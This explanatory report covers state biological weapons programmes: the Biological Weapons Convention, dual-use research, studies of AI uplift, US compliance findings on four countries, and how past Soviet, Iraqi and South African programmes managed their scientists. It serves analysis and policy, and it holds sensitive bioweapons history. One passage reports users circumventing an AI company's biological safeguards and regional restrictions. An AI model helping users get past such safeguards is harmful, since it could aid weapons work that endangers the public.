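# State biological weapons programmes, their scientists and artificial intelligence

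## What is a state biological weapons programme, and where does AI come in?

A biological weapon uses bacteria, viruses or other organisms, or toxins (poisons of the kind living things make), to kill or sicken people, animals or crops. A state biological weapons programme is a government's organised effort to develop them. Any programme that exists today is almost certainly secret, because nearly every government has promised by treaty not to have one, but some governments suspect others of breaking that promise. The scientists who would staff such a programme, like those in hospitals and universities, can now use artificial intelligence (AI) that does skilled research work.

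### A ban that turns on purpose

The treaty is the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. It was the first multilateral treaty to outlaw a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, the treaty page of the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), 189 states are parties and four more have signed without fully joining. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited only the use of biological weapons, which left governments free to build and store them. Parties to the BWC undertake "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain them, so a government cannot excuse a programme by pointing to an enemy's. Parties must also destroy or convert any such weapons they hold, help nobody else get them, and prevent the banned activities on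 their own territory.

The treaty does not list forbidden organisms. Whether a stock is banned depends on its type, quantity and purpose, according to Tuzmukhamedov (2021), a United Nations introductory note to the convention. Article I covers microbes, other biological agents and toxins when their type and amount have "no justification for prophylactic [disease-preventing], protective or other peaceful purposes". It also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use them for hostile ends. A stock of a dangerous bacterium can therefore be lawful in one institute and a treaty violation in another. The treaty sets no limit on quantity, but quantity counts as evidence, because a government holding far more of an agent than its vaccine work could use would need to explain why.

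Article I applies to agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", so it has not needed amending with every advance in biology, as a list would have. It bans a toxin proposed by a computer on the same terms as one from a plant. The drawback of this drafting is that compliance depends on intention, which an outsider cannot determine by examining an organism or a machine.

The BWC also has no inspectors and no international organisation to implement it. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty relies on the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the chemical weapons treaty has its own implementing organisation. Under the BWC, states with a concern may consult one another and may then take a complaint to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. The treaty's Implementation Support Unit in Geneva organises meetings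 and collects paperwork. The parties decided in 2022 to enlarge it from three staff to four, according to the unit's 2023 background paper on the convention.

The Biological Weapons Convention's paperwork consists mainly of annual declarations, which the parties agreed on in 1986 to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". Governments are supposed to report on their research centres, biological defence programmes, unusual outbreaks, past weapons work and vaccine plants, but many do not. Of the 18 parties that the Implementation Support Unit counted in the Middle East region in 2023, only eight had filed in at least three of the previous five years. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes how an earlier attempt to negotiate a binding verification protocol failed, and how a working group is still discussing verification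 ahead of a review conference in 2027.

### Why a vaccine laboratory is hard to read

Vaccine research is an everyday example of why this is difficult. A government institute developing a vaccine against a dangerous disease keeps live samples of the organism, studies how it makes people ill and how the immune system responds, and tests candidate vaccines on animals. If a candidate works, the government builds a plant to make it in bulk. All of these steps are lawful, and the treaty encourages states to exchange equipment and knowledge for such work.

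A government that wanted a weapon would have reasons to want most of the same things: the samples, the understanding of the disease, the animal facilities and the industrial plant. It might well want the vaccine too, to protect its own troops. A visitor to either institute could meet similar people using similar machines. Specialists call such research and tools dual use, meaning that they can serve both peaceful and hostile ends. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a study by the National Academies, the United States' main scientific advisory body, calls some experiments on pathogens "exquisitely dual-use" because the knowledge that could make a disease harder to counter also helps in developing the countermeasure. The study adds that basic biology advances in small increments, which makes it very hard to decide in advance which findings a government ought to protect.

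Defensive research is even closer to weapons research. An army that wants protective masks, detectors or treatments has to know what it is defending against, and some of its research will resemble an attacker's. As Tuzmukhamedov notes, the BWC does not ban research into defences, whether or not it counts as a peaceful purpose. Between 1997 and 2000, a contractor for the US Central Intelligence Agency secretly examined Soviet-made biological bomblets, with the stated purpose of assessing how well they would work. The project's legality under the BWC is still disputed. People will disagree even more about a hidden project that they can see only in fragments.

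The facts that would distinguish weapons work from legitimate work are mostly found outside the laboratory: who ordered the work, what it is for, whether the quantities fit the declared need, and whether anyone is designing a way to deliver the product. These are also the facts a government can most easily keep secret.

### What a programme needs

A state biological weapons programme needs trained people, places for them to work, biological materials, the capacity to produce an agent in quantity, a means of delivering it, and secrecy. Production and delivery require more staff and departments, which makes the programme harder to keep secret. The difficulty of coordinating large teams in secret limited the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, according to *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023), a survey of how AI might alter biological risks.

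Biological weapons take more skill to make than official papers often suggest, although the materials are relatively easy to obtain. The Implementation Support Unit, for example, calls the weapons "relatively easy to develop, transfer and conceal" compared with other weapons of mass destruction. Nuclear controls can concentrate on uranium and plutonium, which are scarce. Biology has no equivalent, since the starting substances occur in nature and ordinary laboratories own much of the equipment. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), a study from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, makes both the point about materials and the point about skills, and names the ability to carry out complex procedures as one of the main barriers for a novice.

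A government can buy buildings and hire biologists for a weapons programme. AI most directly affects what the biologists know and how fast they work, and it affects the programme's other resources only indirectly.

### Two kinds of AI tool

In biology, "AI" can mean two quite different technologies. The first is a general-purpose model, which handles many kinds of task, mostly through language. Chatbots are in this group, as are research agents, which break a goal into steps and carry them out with other software. Such a model can explain a paper, suggest why an experiment failed, write analysis code or plan a study, and it can do similar work in unrelated fields such as tax law. The second is a biological design tool, a model trained on biological data, such as protein or gene sequences, that predicts or proposes molecules or sequences. Sandbrink introduced that term. The National Academies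 prefer "AI-enabled biological tools" for a somewhat wider group. The best-known related tool is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence and won two of its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

Sandbrink expected language models to affect risk mainly by giving more people access to existing knowledge, and design tools to affect it mainly by extending what already sophisticated groups could do. If so, a government should care more about design tools, since its scientists already have access to existing knowledge.

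The division between general-purpose models and specialised biological tools was clearer in 2023 than it is now. General-purpose agents can operate specialised tools on a user's behalf, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), so a scientist may be able to use a design tool through an ordinary conversation. An October update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) described AI "co-scientists" that could independently do some research work, such as generating hypotheses and designing experiments, that had previously taken teams of experts weeks or months. The second report adds that such systems can meaningfully support leading scientists and have rediscovered unpublished findings. They can therefore be useful even to professionals, who may gain little from a chatbot that only explains what is already known.

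The two technologies still need to be assessed separately, because evidence about one does not apply to the other. The National Academies committee, for example, excluded chatbots from its study except as a possible way of operating biological tools, so its conclusions cannot show what a chatbot adds to a weapons programme. Somebody also has to make and test an AI-generated design, such as a proposed molecule, before anyone knows whether it has any practical value, as the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes.

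### Uplift, and the knowledge that is not written down

AI's contribution is usually called uplift, meaning how much better a person or team does a task with AI than with the other resources they have. The size of the uplift therefore depends as much on those other resources as on the AI. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a scheme for testing whether models help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sets the baseline at publicly available resources such as internet search, open literature and community forums.

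The Los Alamos study used a baseline of this kind. Romero-Severson and colleagues asked ten laboratory employees with no experience of bench biology to attempt a harmless three-day exercise. Five had the internet and ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI model since surpassed by newer ones; the other five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with AI finished, compared with one of the five without. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without. Because the final difference was one person and specialists helped participants who got stuck, the results illustrate one way to measure uplift but provide very little evidence of its size. The researchers concluded that uplift "is not well defined" until a study specifies the user and that user's goals and resources.

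The choice of baseline matters greatly for a state programme. The internet is a sensible baseline for an amateur, but a government scientist already has a doctorate, a library, an equipped laboratory, colleagues to consult and perhaps records of earlier secret work. The relevant comparison is between that scientist with AI and the same scientist without it, which a study of beginners does not provide.

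Whether AI helps beginners or professionals more can also depend on whether the gain is measured in relative or absolute terms. In an invented example, AI raises a beginner's chance of completing a task from 1% to 3%, and a professional team's from 50% to 60%. The beginner's chance triples while the team's grows by a fifth, but the team gains ten percentage points and the beginner two. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, expect a similar pattern. They argue that state actors may receive less relative uplift because they start from a high level, but that even modest improvements could matter more in absolute terms when combined with specialist staff, proprietary data and advanced facilities. Their argument rests on reasoning about how resources combine, and they offer no measurement of a state programme.

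Much of the argument about uplift is about tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn through practice and from colleagues and that written instructions do not fully convey. Sandbrink distinguishes several kinds. Somatic knowledge is physical skill, such as the feel of using a pipette, and he expected AI assistants to have little effect on it. "Weak" tacit knowledge consists of small adjustments that nobody has written down but that somebody could put into words. Communal knowledge is spread across a team of people with different specialisms, so no one member holds all of it. He thought AI might supply some of the weak and communal kinds.

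In early trials at Los Alamos, a version of ChatGPT that worked with video and audio kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. A beginner may lose an afternoon to that advice, while a trained technician would ignore it and carry on. Correct advice also helps the two to different degrees, because the technician already has the hands-on skill and lacks, if anything, knowledge from other specialisms.

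Bengio and colleagues report that it is still debated whether AI mainly makes existing experts more efficient or mainly enables novices, and that data on state use are often classified. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that people had used its models in ways that circumvented biological safeguards, including measures meant to keep out users in certain regions. The Congressional Research Service, summarising that report for the US Congress, stresses that Anthropic called the people involved "working scientists" and did not assert that they intended harm. The purpose of a request to a model, like that of a vaccine laboratory, can be ambiguous. What changes when a government that already employs scientists also has capable AI?

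## Which governments are suspected, and how good is the evidence?

The main public list of suspected governments comes from a single government, the United States. US law requires the president to report to Congress every year on whether other countries are keeping their arms control promises. The State Department writes the report, with the agreement of the director of national intelligence. The latest edition, the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), covers 2024. Its biological chapter has entries on Russia, North Korea, China and Iran. The department does not appear to have published a 2026 edition.

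### Two violations and two concerns

The department finds a "violation" when the US government has determined that a country's conduct breaks a treaty. It records a "compliance concern" when officials have reason to believe that a country may have broken a treaty, but the facts or the law are too uncertain for a determination. For 2024, it found Russia and North Korea in violation of the BWC and assessed that both have offensive programmes. It recorded only compliance concerns about China and Iran.

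The US intelligence agencies' separate *Annual Threat Assessment* of March 2026 is more guarded (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026). It mostly refers to chemical and biological weapons together, as "CBW", so readers often cannot tell which kind the agencies mean.

| Country | State Department's finding for 2024 | Intelligence agencies, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Violation: maintains an offensive programme | Probably has the knowledge and capability to produce and use traditional pathogens and toxins; its scientists are still developing new chemical and biological capabilities |
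| North Korea | Violation: has an offensive programme | Probably has the same knowledge and capability; still pursues pathogens that cause highly infectious or contagious disease |
| China | Concern: past activities with potential weapons applications; too little information to tell whether it eliminated its historical programme | Probably has the same knowledge and capability |
| Iran | Concern: has not abandoned its intention to research agents and toxins for offensive purposes | Had not abandoned that intention before the US-Israeli military campaign of early 2026 |

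Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, confirmed in April 1992 that the Soviet Union had run a biological weapons programme. The State Department assesses that Russia absorbed that programme instead of dismantling it, and that Russia can now produce and deploy agents for a range of military purposes. As evidence, the department cites the continuing renovation of a defence ministry institute at Sergiyev Posad where Soviet scientists had worked on viruses as weapons, military sites that remain closed to outsiders, and legislation that makes it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet programme. The public text of the assessment does not identify any agent that Russia makes today or any order to make one.

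The department is just as firm about North Korea, but almost all the detail is about capability. According to the entry, North Korea could make bacteria, viruses and toxins for military use, can genetically engineer biological products, and has biotechnology and arms factories that could support a programme. Part of the genetic engineering claim comes from North Korea's own State Academy of Sciences.

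The department assesses that China had an offensive programme from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s, and no available information shows that China destroyed or converted what was left of it. Its present-day complaint is that Chinese military medical institutions did toxin and biotechnology research in 2024 that had potential weapons applications, and that China leaves its research on marine toxins out of its treaty declarations. The department does not state that China has an offensive programme now.

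In its entry on Iran, the department says it believes that the country could use legitimate health and defence research to make lethal agents if its leaders demanded it. The department does not know whether those leaders have ordered anyone to keep that option open, and it admits that it has difficulty distinguishing some of Iran's lawful research from prohibited work.

### One sentence about AI

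AI comes up once in the biological chapter, in the entry on China. The department writes that China "probably is capable of using publicly available" AI and machine-learning tools to advance work with weapons applications. This is a judgement about ability, and because the tools are public, it would apply to any country with competent computational biologists. The department identifies no model, institute, project or result.

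The Washington Times (2025) opened its story by reporting that China's military "is using artificial intelligence as part of the effort", and quoted the much weaker official sentence further down. A year later the US intelligence agencies had still not made the stronger claim in public. In their 2026 assessment they discuss AI's potential in weapons design generally, and elsewhere the possible dangers of bioinformatics and synthetic biology, but they do not connect AI with any state's biological work.

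According to the State Department's nuclear chapter, Russia and North Korea signed a treaty in June 2024 in which they promised to cooperate in several scientific fields, including biology, AI, space and information technology. This is not evidence of joint weapons work.

Claims about what a country could do are easy to make and hard to refute. Arnold and Mauroni (2026), in *Possible Is Not Plausible*, argue that discussion of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has become fantastical. The official sentence on China is modest by comparison, but it describes 2024. Publicly available AI has improved a great deal since then, so the same sentence would be a bigger claim if the department wrote it today, though still a claim about ability.

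### What the accused governments reply

None of the four governments admits to a current programme. The State Department summarises their BWC declarations, which are due each year. Russia files every year and reports "nothing new to declare" about its defensive research, without revealing its defence ministry sites. China has filed every year since 1989 and has never disclosed an offensive programme, past or present. Iran has filed only twice since 2011; in earlier declarations it said it had no biological defence programme but had carried out "some defensive studies". North Korea filed once, in 1990, and said it had nothing relevant to declare.

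An honest government and a dishonest one could both give most of these answers, and missing paperwork does not distinguish them either. The State Department counted a little over 110 of the treaty's 186 parties as having filed in 2024. About two in five filed nothing, and the department accuses very few of those of making weapons.

Talks have not helped much. By April 2022 Chinese officials had refused for two years running to discuss the biological concerns with US officials, according to The Washington Times (2022). The State Department held no discussions with Russia or Iran on the subject in 2024.

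Moscow also responds by accusing the United States of running weapons laboratories in Ukraine. In Sputnik's *US’ Biolab Network Used to Target Enemies Worldwide* (2026), an article from Russian state media, a campaigner claims that the US military administers all of them. The article documents Russia's position but is not evidence that the claim is true. The US government describes its support for foreign laboratories as lawful help against disease. However, it certifies its own compliance in the same annual report in which it judges other countries' compliance.

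### Accusations that come and go

US assessments have changed considerably over the years, as Elisa Harris showed for North Korea in a 2020 study for the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute. In 2001 the State Department accused North Korea of having developed and produced biological agents, and in 2005 it described signs of a mature offensive programme. It dropped the charge of violation in 2010. By 2016 the biological chapter covered only Russia, and officials said they had too little information to include other countries. In 2019 the department renewed its earlier accusation against North Korea but admitted that the US government had only fragmented insight into the programme. The 2025 entry repeats the accusation without that admission.

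The 2005 edition also named Cuba and Syria, as Arms Control Today reported at the time, but neither has a biological entry for 2024. The assessment of Russia was more cautious in 2018 and 2019 than it is now, as a comparison of those editions by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation shows.

New intelligence may explain some of these changes, and definitions explain others. In 2018 the department noted that some parts of an offensive programme, such as research, planning or military doctrine, did not violate the treaty, so a country's absence from the list did not clear it. Harris complained that US officials had used the term "biological warfare program" for decades without defining it. The 2025 edition defines it as a leadership-approved effort to acquire, develop, modify, produce or retain agents for possible use as weapons. One activity from a short list that includes research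 may be enough. The UN inspectors who dealt with Iraq in the early 2000s used a stricter standard, looking for a political decision, knowledge of the agents, infrastructure with trained staff, delivery systems and concealment. Harris judged that, by this standard, one could say at most that North Korea may have, or may once have had, a programme. A small research effort approved by a country's leader could therefore meet the US definition but not the inspectors' standard.

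Critics from different political camps have found the reports thin. In *Annual Compliance Report*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Spring and Dodge (2012) called that year's edition "an exercise in ambiguity". The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* (2020) criticised officials for offering little evidence. The State Department's partial answer is that it puts some findings in secret annexes. Governments have good reason to protect informants and collection methods, but readers of the public version cannot tell how much evidence lies behind a claim that is stated without support.

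Ford (2020) wrote in *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, while he was a US assistant secretary of state, that Moscow's noncompliance had closely followed the international climate, from Cold War tension to relaxation and back. That may be true, but accusations would show the same pattern if officials looked harder for violations, or spoke more freely about them, when relations were bad.

South Korea has more to fear from the North than any other country does, but its public claims about the North's biological weapons have become weaker. In 2001 its defence ministry reported a northern stockpile of 2,500 to 5,000 tons of chemical and biological weapons, while a ministry handbook from the same year described the stockpile as chemical only. From 2006 the ministry referred only to agents that the North could, or might be able to, produce. By late 2017 the South Korean government held 1,350 doses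 of anthrax vaccine, very few for a country expecting an anthrax attack. But one specialist whom Harris consulted thought bureaucracy and culture might explain the delay.

European governments reported at the Munich Security Conference that someone had used epibatidine, a nerve poison from dart frogs (Giordano, 2026, *Breaking (Bad) Biotech*). A rare toxin found after an attack is stronger evidence than a building or a budget, but it is evidence of a poisoning, which a government could carry out without the capacity to produce weapons in bulk.

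### Why buildings and budgets prove little

A government might renovate an old virus institute like the one at Sergiyev Posad to make weapons, to develop vaccines for its army, or to stop the viruses from escaping. Satellite images can show the construction, but not which of these purposes it serves. The State Department says the modernised infrastructure "could support" an offensive programme.

Military funding is not clear evidence of a weapons programme either. The Washington Times reports that US intelligence agencies suspect China of using research on seafood poisoning as cover for weapons work on marine toxins. But these toxins also poison people who eat shellfish, so a country that eats a lot of seafood has reason to study them.

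Vaccinating soldiers against anthrax can look like preparation to attack with it. In 2020 a US Army publication noted that a North Korean soldier who defected had received an anthrax vaccine. Harris replied that North Korea follows the vaccination policy of the former Soviet bloc, and that the United States vaccinates its troops in South Korea against anthrax too. Either army could interpret the other's vaccinations this way.

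In June 2015, North Korean television showed a new biopesticide plant with modern fermenters, the vessels in which factories grow microbes. Harris, drawing on the work of the scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, points out that owning such equipment does not make a workforce able to produce weapons. The staff would need years of stable conditions to adapt their industrial skills to military work.

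More recently, an employee of a Russian plague research institute died in autumn 2026, and Russian officials gave conflicting accounts, according to the Atlantic Council's *Five things to know about the death at Russia’s anti-plague laboratory* (2026). The officials may have been hiding a weapons secret, but they could equally have been hiding a safety failure, or they may not yet have known what had happened.

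### Wrong in both directions

The Soviet Union joined the BWC in 1975 and broke it on a very large scale. The US government suspected violations and discussed them in a report to Congress in January 1984, but it had little idea of the programme's size until Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Soviet scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described it.

The United States made the opposite mistake about Iraq. In February 2003 its secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile factories for biological agents. The claim rested largely on an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, to whom US agencies had almost no direct access and who later admitted lying. The United States and its allies invaded the next month, and the teams that then searched the country found no biological weapons programme. Harris notes that US assessments of Libya in the early 2000s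 were wrong in the same way.

The error about Iraq was easier to make because an earlier accusation had been right. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors confirmed intelligence agencies' claims that Iraq had an offensive programme. In 2003, analysts concluded too much from that record and from Iraq's habit of obstructing inspectors. Much of the public case against Russia also relies on a past programme and present secrecy.

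In each episode, one human source mattered more than any photograph, but Curveball, unlike Pasechnik, did not tell the truth. Readers of the 2025 compliance report cannot know whether its claims about Russia and North Korea rest on a human source or, if they do, whether that source is truthful.

### What one may assert

The Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme after promising not to. The US government assesses that Russia and North Korea have programmes now, but their existence is an inference. The inference is stronger for Russia, which inherited a known programme and still keeps the main military sites closed. For North Korea, Harris found nothing in the official record up to 2020 to show an advanced effort, and the 2025 entry adds mainly claims about capability. China and Iran are suspects. Each does research with possible weapons uses and has not fully accounted for it, but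 the US government has not concluded that either has an active programme. Of the four countries, China is the only one for which US officials have publicly raised the use of AI in biological weapons work, and only as something it could probably do.

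## How did past programmes recruit, organise and keep their scientists?

Outsiders cannot say how many scientists work in a Russian or North Korean weapons programme today. Historians know much more about the earlier Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes, because people who worked in them later talked to foreign governments, UN inspectors, researchers or a truth commission. All three countries had signed the BWC, so each had to find scientists, give them a plausible employer and keep them quiet, though on very different scales.

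| | Soviet Union, 1970s to 1992 | Iraq, 1974 to 1991 | South Africa's Project Coast, 1981 to early 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 65,000, of whom roughly 30,000 worked in the civilian agency Biopreparat | About 500 | About 120 at the chemical company; about 43 technical professionals at the biological one |
| Recruits | Leading graduates of the top universities | Top graduates at first, party loyalists later | Academics, their colleagues and a few conscripts |
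| Cover | A civilian agency for medical and microbiological industry | A research institute, later agricultural research | Private companies |
| Management | Defence ministry, Communist Party and KGB, with many separate units | A few men close to Saddam Hussein | One army doctor with little supervision |
| Results | Several types of weapon and very large production capacity | Filled bombs and warheads of doubtful effectiveness | Poisons for assassination; no evidence of large-scale biological production |

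The Soviet and Iraqi staff numbers are estimates. *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, Smithson's 2025 comparison of the two programmes, relies heavily for the Soviet side on Ken Alibek, a military doctor who became deputy director of Biopreparat and left for the United States in 1992. US officials concluded that Alibek had exaggerated how much the programme produced, although later visits to its factories revealed an enormous capacity. The Iraqi figure is Smithson's own estimate, based partly on interviews with inspectors. The Soviet total also includes many engineers and technicians. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that between 1,000 and 2,000 Biopreparat scientists were experts on deadly pathogens.

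### Institutes, ministries and front companies

The Soviet army had run a biological programme since 1928. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that in the late 1930s Stalin's security police arrested many microbiologists to get their expertise cheaply and put them to work in prison laboratories. Some chose to keep working in the same institutes after their release.

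The programme that the Soviet leadership approved around 1971 needed a different kind of recruit because it depended on genetic engineering. The country was far behind in that field because Stalin had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics. Some of the pressure for the programme came from scientists. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who was well connected in the Kremlin, argued that weapons development needed the latest biotechnology. Zilinskas describes Soviet bioscientists playing "the military card" to get genetic engineering established in their country at all.

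In 1973 the Soviet government founded Biopreparat to give the expanded programme a civilian front. Nearly 40 of the programme's facilities belonged to it, and many of them did make medicines or veterinary products for sale. The defence ministry financed and supervised the weapons work and supplied most of the staff.

Iraq started its biological weapons programme in 1974 with an institute named after the medieval scholar Ibn al-Haytham. The institute came under the ministry of higher education but was funded by Iraqi intelligence, according to the Washington Institute's *Iraq's Biological Warfare Program* (1998). The Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, reported that the institute had recruited the best graduating students. Smithson adds that it attracted them with graduate study and foreign travel. The government nevertheless closed the institute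 in 1978, officially because of its poor results, according to the UN inspectors of UNMOVIC (2005).

When Iraq resumed work on biological weapons in 1983, a scientist again helped to start it. Nassir al-Hindawi, a university professor, sent the leadership a proposal, which the president's office passed on to the country's main chemical weapons site. Rihab Taha, who had just completed a doctorate in Britain, took charge of the site's research team. The general who ran the site reportedly told her that he "did not want research to put on a shelf". In 1987 her group moved to a centre under the security service, with agricultural research as its cover. By then, loyalty to the ruling Ba'ath Party counted for more in the programme than grades and technical skill. Scientists competed for funds by pitching pet projects to officials who may not have understood them.

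Project Coast combined chemical and biological work. Wouter Basson, a young army doctor, designed it after a trip abroad in 1981. He came back reporting that other countries used civilian fronts for their offensive research. *The South African Chemical and Biological Warfare Program* (Gould and Folb, 2000) points out that he was wrong about Western programmes. His description fits Biopreparat better. The defence force acted on his report by setting up companies that looked private but depended on military contracts: Delta G Scientific for chemistry, Roodeplaat Research Laboratories for biology, and a third to channel the money. The research companies could pay more than the army, and their scientists could mix freely with colleagues abroad.

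The programme recruited through acquaintances. Basson chose the first scientists, who suggested others. Daan Goosen, who directed an animal research centre at the University of Pretoria, became the first head of the biological company and hired many people from universities, especially his own.

Supervision was just as informal. The committee of senior officers in charge met about once a year, mainly to discuss the budget. Basson was its secretary and link to the companies, and he was the only constant member of the working group that was supposed to plan the research. Scientists from the companies later testified that they had never heard of that group. *South Africa's chemical and biological warfare programme 1981* (Gould 2005), a doctoral thesis that draws on more than 50 interviews, describes a poorly managed project whose leader had "an inordinate amount of freedom". The officers later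 said they had known little, and Gould and Folb left open whether this was true or a way of protecting themselves.

### Who knew what

Biopreparat hired most of its young scientists for what looked like basic research, such as studying how a microbe causes disease. Managers told them not to discuss their work with people in neighbouring laboratories, which seemed odd to anyone trained in science. This practice of telling each person about only part of the work is called compartmentalisation. Employees learned more only if they did well enough to be promoted.

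Smithson describes four levels of access, based on Alibek's account and her own interviews with more than 100 former Soviet weapons scientists. Newcomers knew little beyond their research task. At the second level, officials said the work was only for defence against an aggressive American weapons programme. This evidently did not convince everyone, as one scientist threw up within minutes of reaching that level. At the third level, officials admitted that the work was offensive and gave an overview of some projects. Scientists at the fourth level learned about specific weapons and some of the connections between them. Everyone signed a new promise of secrecy at each level.

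The explanation was also false, because President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969. But the Soviet state censored the press and let only a handful of its most trusted weapons scientists travel abroad, so few of the programme's scientists could have checked the explanation.

Historians disagree about how much Biopreparat's managers knew about the Soviet programme. According to Smithson, top staff such as Alibek could obtain information about all of it. Zilinskas writes that even the managers lacked the clearance to know about decisions made by the Politburo and the general staff. They learned some of what they knew from military scientists, while working or relaxing with them. The military side's documents remain secret, and the officers who ran it have spoken of it only to deny that it existed or that it was offensive. Western accounts of the Soviet programme therefore mostly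 cover its civilian half.

Probably few scientists were completely unaware of the nature of their work. Soviet newcomers noticed unusual security at nearby buildings and suspected the reason, but did not dare to say so. In South Africa, most recruits realised that the military was involved when they had to sign secrecy documents. Schalk van Rensburg, a scientist at the biological company, later testified about a list of 163 of its projects. He said that about two thirds concerned potentially lethal toxins, and that only 6% of those dealt with treating or neutralising the poison. A scientist working on one project could have believed that it was defensive, but this would have been hard to believe after seeing the whole list.

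### Why they joined, and why they stayed

These scientists mostly wanted ordinary things. The South African companies offered high salaries and let researchers spend much of their time on their own work. Leading Soviet weapons scientists got good pay, awards, promotion, special holidays and access to Party shops that sold goods other citizens could not buy. Around 1975, military funding also gave ambitious Soviet biologists one of their few chances to do modern genetics.

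Many also thought they were serving their country. South African scientists told the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated the crimes of the apartheid era, that they had believed their country was at war and under threat of chemical and biological attack. Most of them supported apartheid, openly or tacitly. Johan Koekemoer, a chemist at Delta G, considered his work no different from that of British and American defence laboratories.

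Fear did more to keep scientists in a programme than to bring them in. Soviet weapons scientists lived in remote closed cities that did not appear on maps, and the KGB watched them constantly. Many objected to the work but believed they would face extreme consequences if they resigned. In Iraq, a scientist who fell out of favour risked torture or execution. South African scientists who developed moral doubts, by contrast, usually said they stayed because they needed the job.

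People also found ways to excuse their work. Basson told his scientists that they were no more to blame than a gun dealer whose customer misuses a revolver. Van Rensburg advised on a project to develop a contraceptive that could be given to women without their knowledge. He doubted the official reason for it, but he thought the project would probably yield nothing for ten years and might meanwhile earn the company some money.

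Nearly all this evidence comes from the scientists themselves, who spoke after the programmes had ended and often had a reputation or an amnesty at stake. Gould found that her interviewees wanted to appear in a particular light, and she checked their stories against one another and against documents. The scientists' admissions that they were ambitious or needed the money are easier to believe than their claims of ignorance, because they had less to gain by admitting these motives.

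### Why large programmes achieved less than their size suggests

The Soviet Union had plenty of money and talent, but its leaders got less than they had hoped for. The best-known explanation comes from the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, whose article *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012) argues that a programme can gather the necessary information and expertise and still fail. In 2014 she expanded the article into a book that also covers the former American programme and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo. She debated it with four reviewers in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016).

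She begins by arguing that people pass on tacit knowledge only through direct contact, and some of it only through long collaboration. She points to a controversial influenza study that took ten years of preparation and four of research. The team reported it in an eight-page article, which would give an outsider very little of what the team knew.

Such knowledge is also easy to lose. In the early 2000s, after a wave of retirements, the US government had trouble reproducing a foam it had previously made for Trident missile warheads. The American and Soviet biological programmes both suffered long delays and repeated failures when they moved work between sites or teams.

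If skill is spread among people in this way, a programme's results depend on whether they can work together. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley therefore examines how each programme divided its work, how its managers behaved and whether its specialists understood one another. She also considers outside conditions, such as foreign help, the economy and how much the country's leaders cared about the programme.

Secrecy interferes with almost all of this. To avoid detection, a government separates its teams, puts its sites far apart and chooses people for loyalty. Scientists who cannot compare results miss each other's mistakes, and frightened ones may falsify their results, as some did in the Soviet programme. She therefore defends the BWC against critics who complain that it drove weapons programmes underground, where they are harder to find. She agrees that it did, but argues that secrecy also made them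 slower and less competent.

As evidence, she says that by the 1960s the Soviet programme had achieved about as much as the American one, despite starting some 20 years earlier. In its last two decades the Soviet programme was illegal and much larger, but in her judgement it produced no weapon based on a genetically engineered agent. A free scientific community was not enough for the American programme either. Its managers reorganised it repeatedly, politicians gave it low priority, and after nearly three decades it had not produced a weapon that suited the armed forces.

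Kathleen Vogel, who has often worked with her, came to a similar view by studying a former Soviet production plant in Kazakhstan. In *Analyzing knowledge production in Soviet bioweapons development* she concludes that developing a useful weapon is "not merely reducible to money, recipes, equipment, and infrastructure", because the skills lie in the accumulated experience of the people who did the work. Her later book, *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?*, examines how US analysts judge such programmes, including the case of the Iraqi mobile laboratories that turned out not to exist. Vogel argues that analysts gave most weight to technical factors and neglected the social conditions that determine whether anyone can use the technology. In 2015 the US delegation to a BWC meeting presented a paper on tacit knowledge that cited both scholars.

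### What the critics say

The four reviewers accepted that biological weapons are harder to make than officials had assumed, but they were less sure that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had explained the differences between programmes.

Jacques Hymans, who studies nuclear proliferation, complained that she never made clear what counts as success. Armies want weapons that are predictable and do not harm their own troops, but a programme can fail to produce such weapons and still be able to kill many people. He cited the 1979 accident at Sverdlovsk, where anthrax escaped from a Soviet military site and killed dozens of people downwind. He thought it might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had been different.

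Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that an agent alone is not a weapon. By her definition, a government has a biological weapon when it has developed, produced and tested an agent and a means of delivery that could cause mass casualties. The United States and the Soviet Union met that standard, while Iraq and South Africa did not. The definition is reasonable, but it limits her conclusion. The Soviet programme was secretive, fragmented and wasteful and still produced weapons of mass killing, so poor organisation can make a large programme slow and expensive without stopping it.

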